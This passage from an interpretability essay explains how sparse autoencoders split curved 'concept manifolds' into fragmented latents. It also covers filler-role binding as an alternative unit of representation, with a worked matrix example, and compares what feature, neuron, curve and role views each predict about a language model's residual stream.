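If a sparse autoencoder represents points on a unit circle with evenly spaced latents and only one may be active at a time, the largest squared reconstruction error is 0.5 with four latents, 0.095 with ten and 0.008 with 36. Each increase in dictionary size reduces the error, so training favors dividing the circle further even when there is no new structure to find. If two latents may be active, four are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

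In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call these two solutions local and global. In a local solution, each latent covers one stretch of the curve, while in a global one, a small group of latents spans the whole space that contains the curve. They found that real SAEs mix the two in a fragmented way, which they call "dilution". A researcher who looks at one latent at a time could easily miss the curve as a result.

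Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity of describing the count with ten latents and their many connections when the curve describes it as one quantity. Labels can also hide that the latents belong together. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a follow-up on open models, found similar latents, but their automatic labels often missed their role in counting.

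But latents also led Gurnee and colleagues to the curve. They had first tried probing and patching without latents and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The curve was easy to study because they knew which variable to plot. For a concept like "legal risk", nobody knows what that variable would be, and latents may be the only practical way to start.

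### Contents bound to roles

A plain sum of features can't represent who did what to whom. "The actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" contain the same words. An SAE can handle this with separate latents for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", but then nothing in the dictionary connects the two latents.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks bind a content, or filler, to a role. If $f_i$ is a filler's vector and $r_i$ a role's vector, the representation is

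$$\sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top$$

Suppose "actor" is $(1, 2)$, "chef" is $(2, -1)$, the subject role is $(1, 0)$ and the object role is $(0, 1)$. The two sentences, leaving out the verb, become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the fillers without roles would give $(3, 1)$ for both sentences. Multiplying either matrix by the subject role returns its first column, which is the subject's vector. The dot product of that column with $(1, 2)$ is 5 for the first sentence and 0 for the second, so this dot product works like an SAE latent for "actor as subject".

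Zhang and McCoy used this idea to build SAEs without the usual training. They fitted fillers and roles to the activations of six language and embedding models on sentences of this form, built from 77 occupations and five verbs. A dictionary with one latent for each filler-role pair needs 159 latents, while the structured account needs 82 fillers and three roles.

The constructed latents detected the right word in the right role with 95–100% accuracy, measured as the chance that a latent is more active when its concept is present than when it is absent. Ordinary TopK SAEs scored 73–98%. But the construction used the known words and roles, so the fairer comparison is with SAEs trained on the same information, which scored 97–100%.

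Reconstruction is weaker evidence for the theory. The constructed SAEs explained over 98% of the variance in the three language models, but the filler-role formula is only reported to explain more than 60%. An SAE latent can take any value, while the formula treats each pairing as present or absent, so the SAE may capture variation that the theory doesn't explain.

The sentences also follow one template, and the researchers chose the roles themselves. Their most distinctive result comes from an exploratory experiment that omitted some filler-role pairings from the fitting data. Because the formula had learned each filler and role from other sentences, it still approximated the activations for the omitted pairings, which a dictionary of unrelated latents cannot do.

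### What each view predicts

The line-breaking task could help distinguish these views. Researchers could train SAEs with several sizes and seeds on a model's activations, leaving out some combinations of character count and line width.

| Proposed unit | What should stay the same between SAEs | What should work on the missing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | The individual latents | Separate latents for count and width |
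| Neurons | The neurons whose ablation disrupts line breaks, whatever the SAE learned | Descriptions of those neurons |
| Curves | The six-dimensional space, while latents divide it differently | Moving smoothly along the curve |
| Fillers and roles | The vectors for counts and for the two roles | Combining a known count with a known role |

The evidence is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues found the count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, as the feature view predicts. But some of these latents split by line width, which suggests that a larger dictionary can also learn combinations of features.

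Several of these views can be true together. For a fixed role, binding is a linear operation on the filler, so the same curve of numbers could appear once in the role "characters so far" and again in the role "line width". An attention head could then compare the two copies by rotating one onto the other, much as Gurnee and colleagues observed. The filler would be a position on the curve, and each SAE latent would represent a stretch of the curve in a particular role.

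The residual stream can also be in superposition when no single neuron combines unrelated concepts. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feedforward neurons, and each adds a vector to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 vectors per dimension. If even a tenth of the neurons add something distinct, the residual stream must represent more things than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Cammarata's evidence counts against networks combining unrelated concepts in one neuron, but not against superposition in the residual stream.

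This suggests that different parts of the network need different units. Neurons are a natural unit for computation in the feedforward layers, because these layers apply a non-linear step to each value separately. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so features, curves or bound roles may describe its contents better. The comparison of counts with widths takes place in attention, which has no neurons of this kind, so a neuron-based account would still need something like weight components to explain it.
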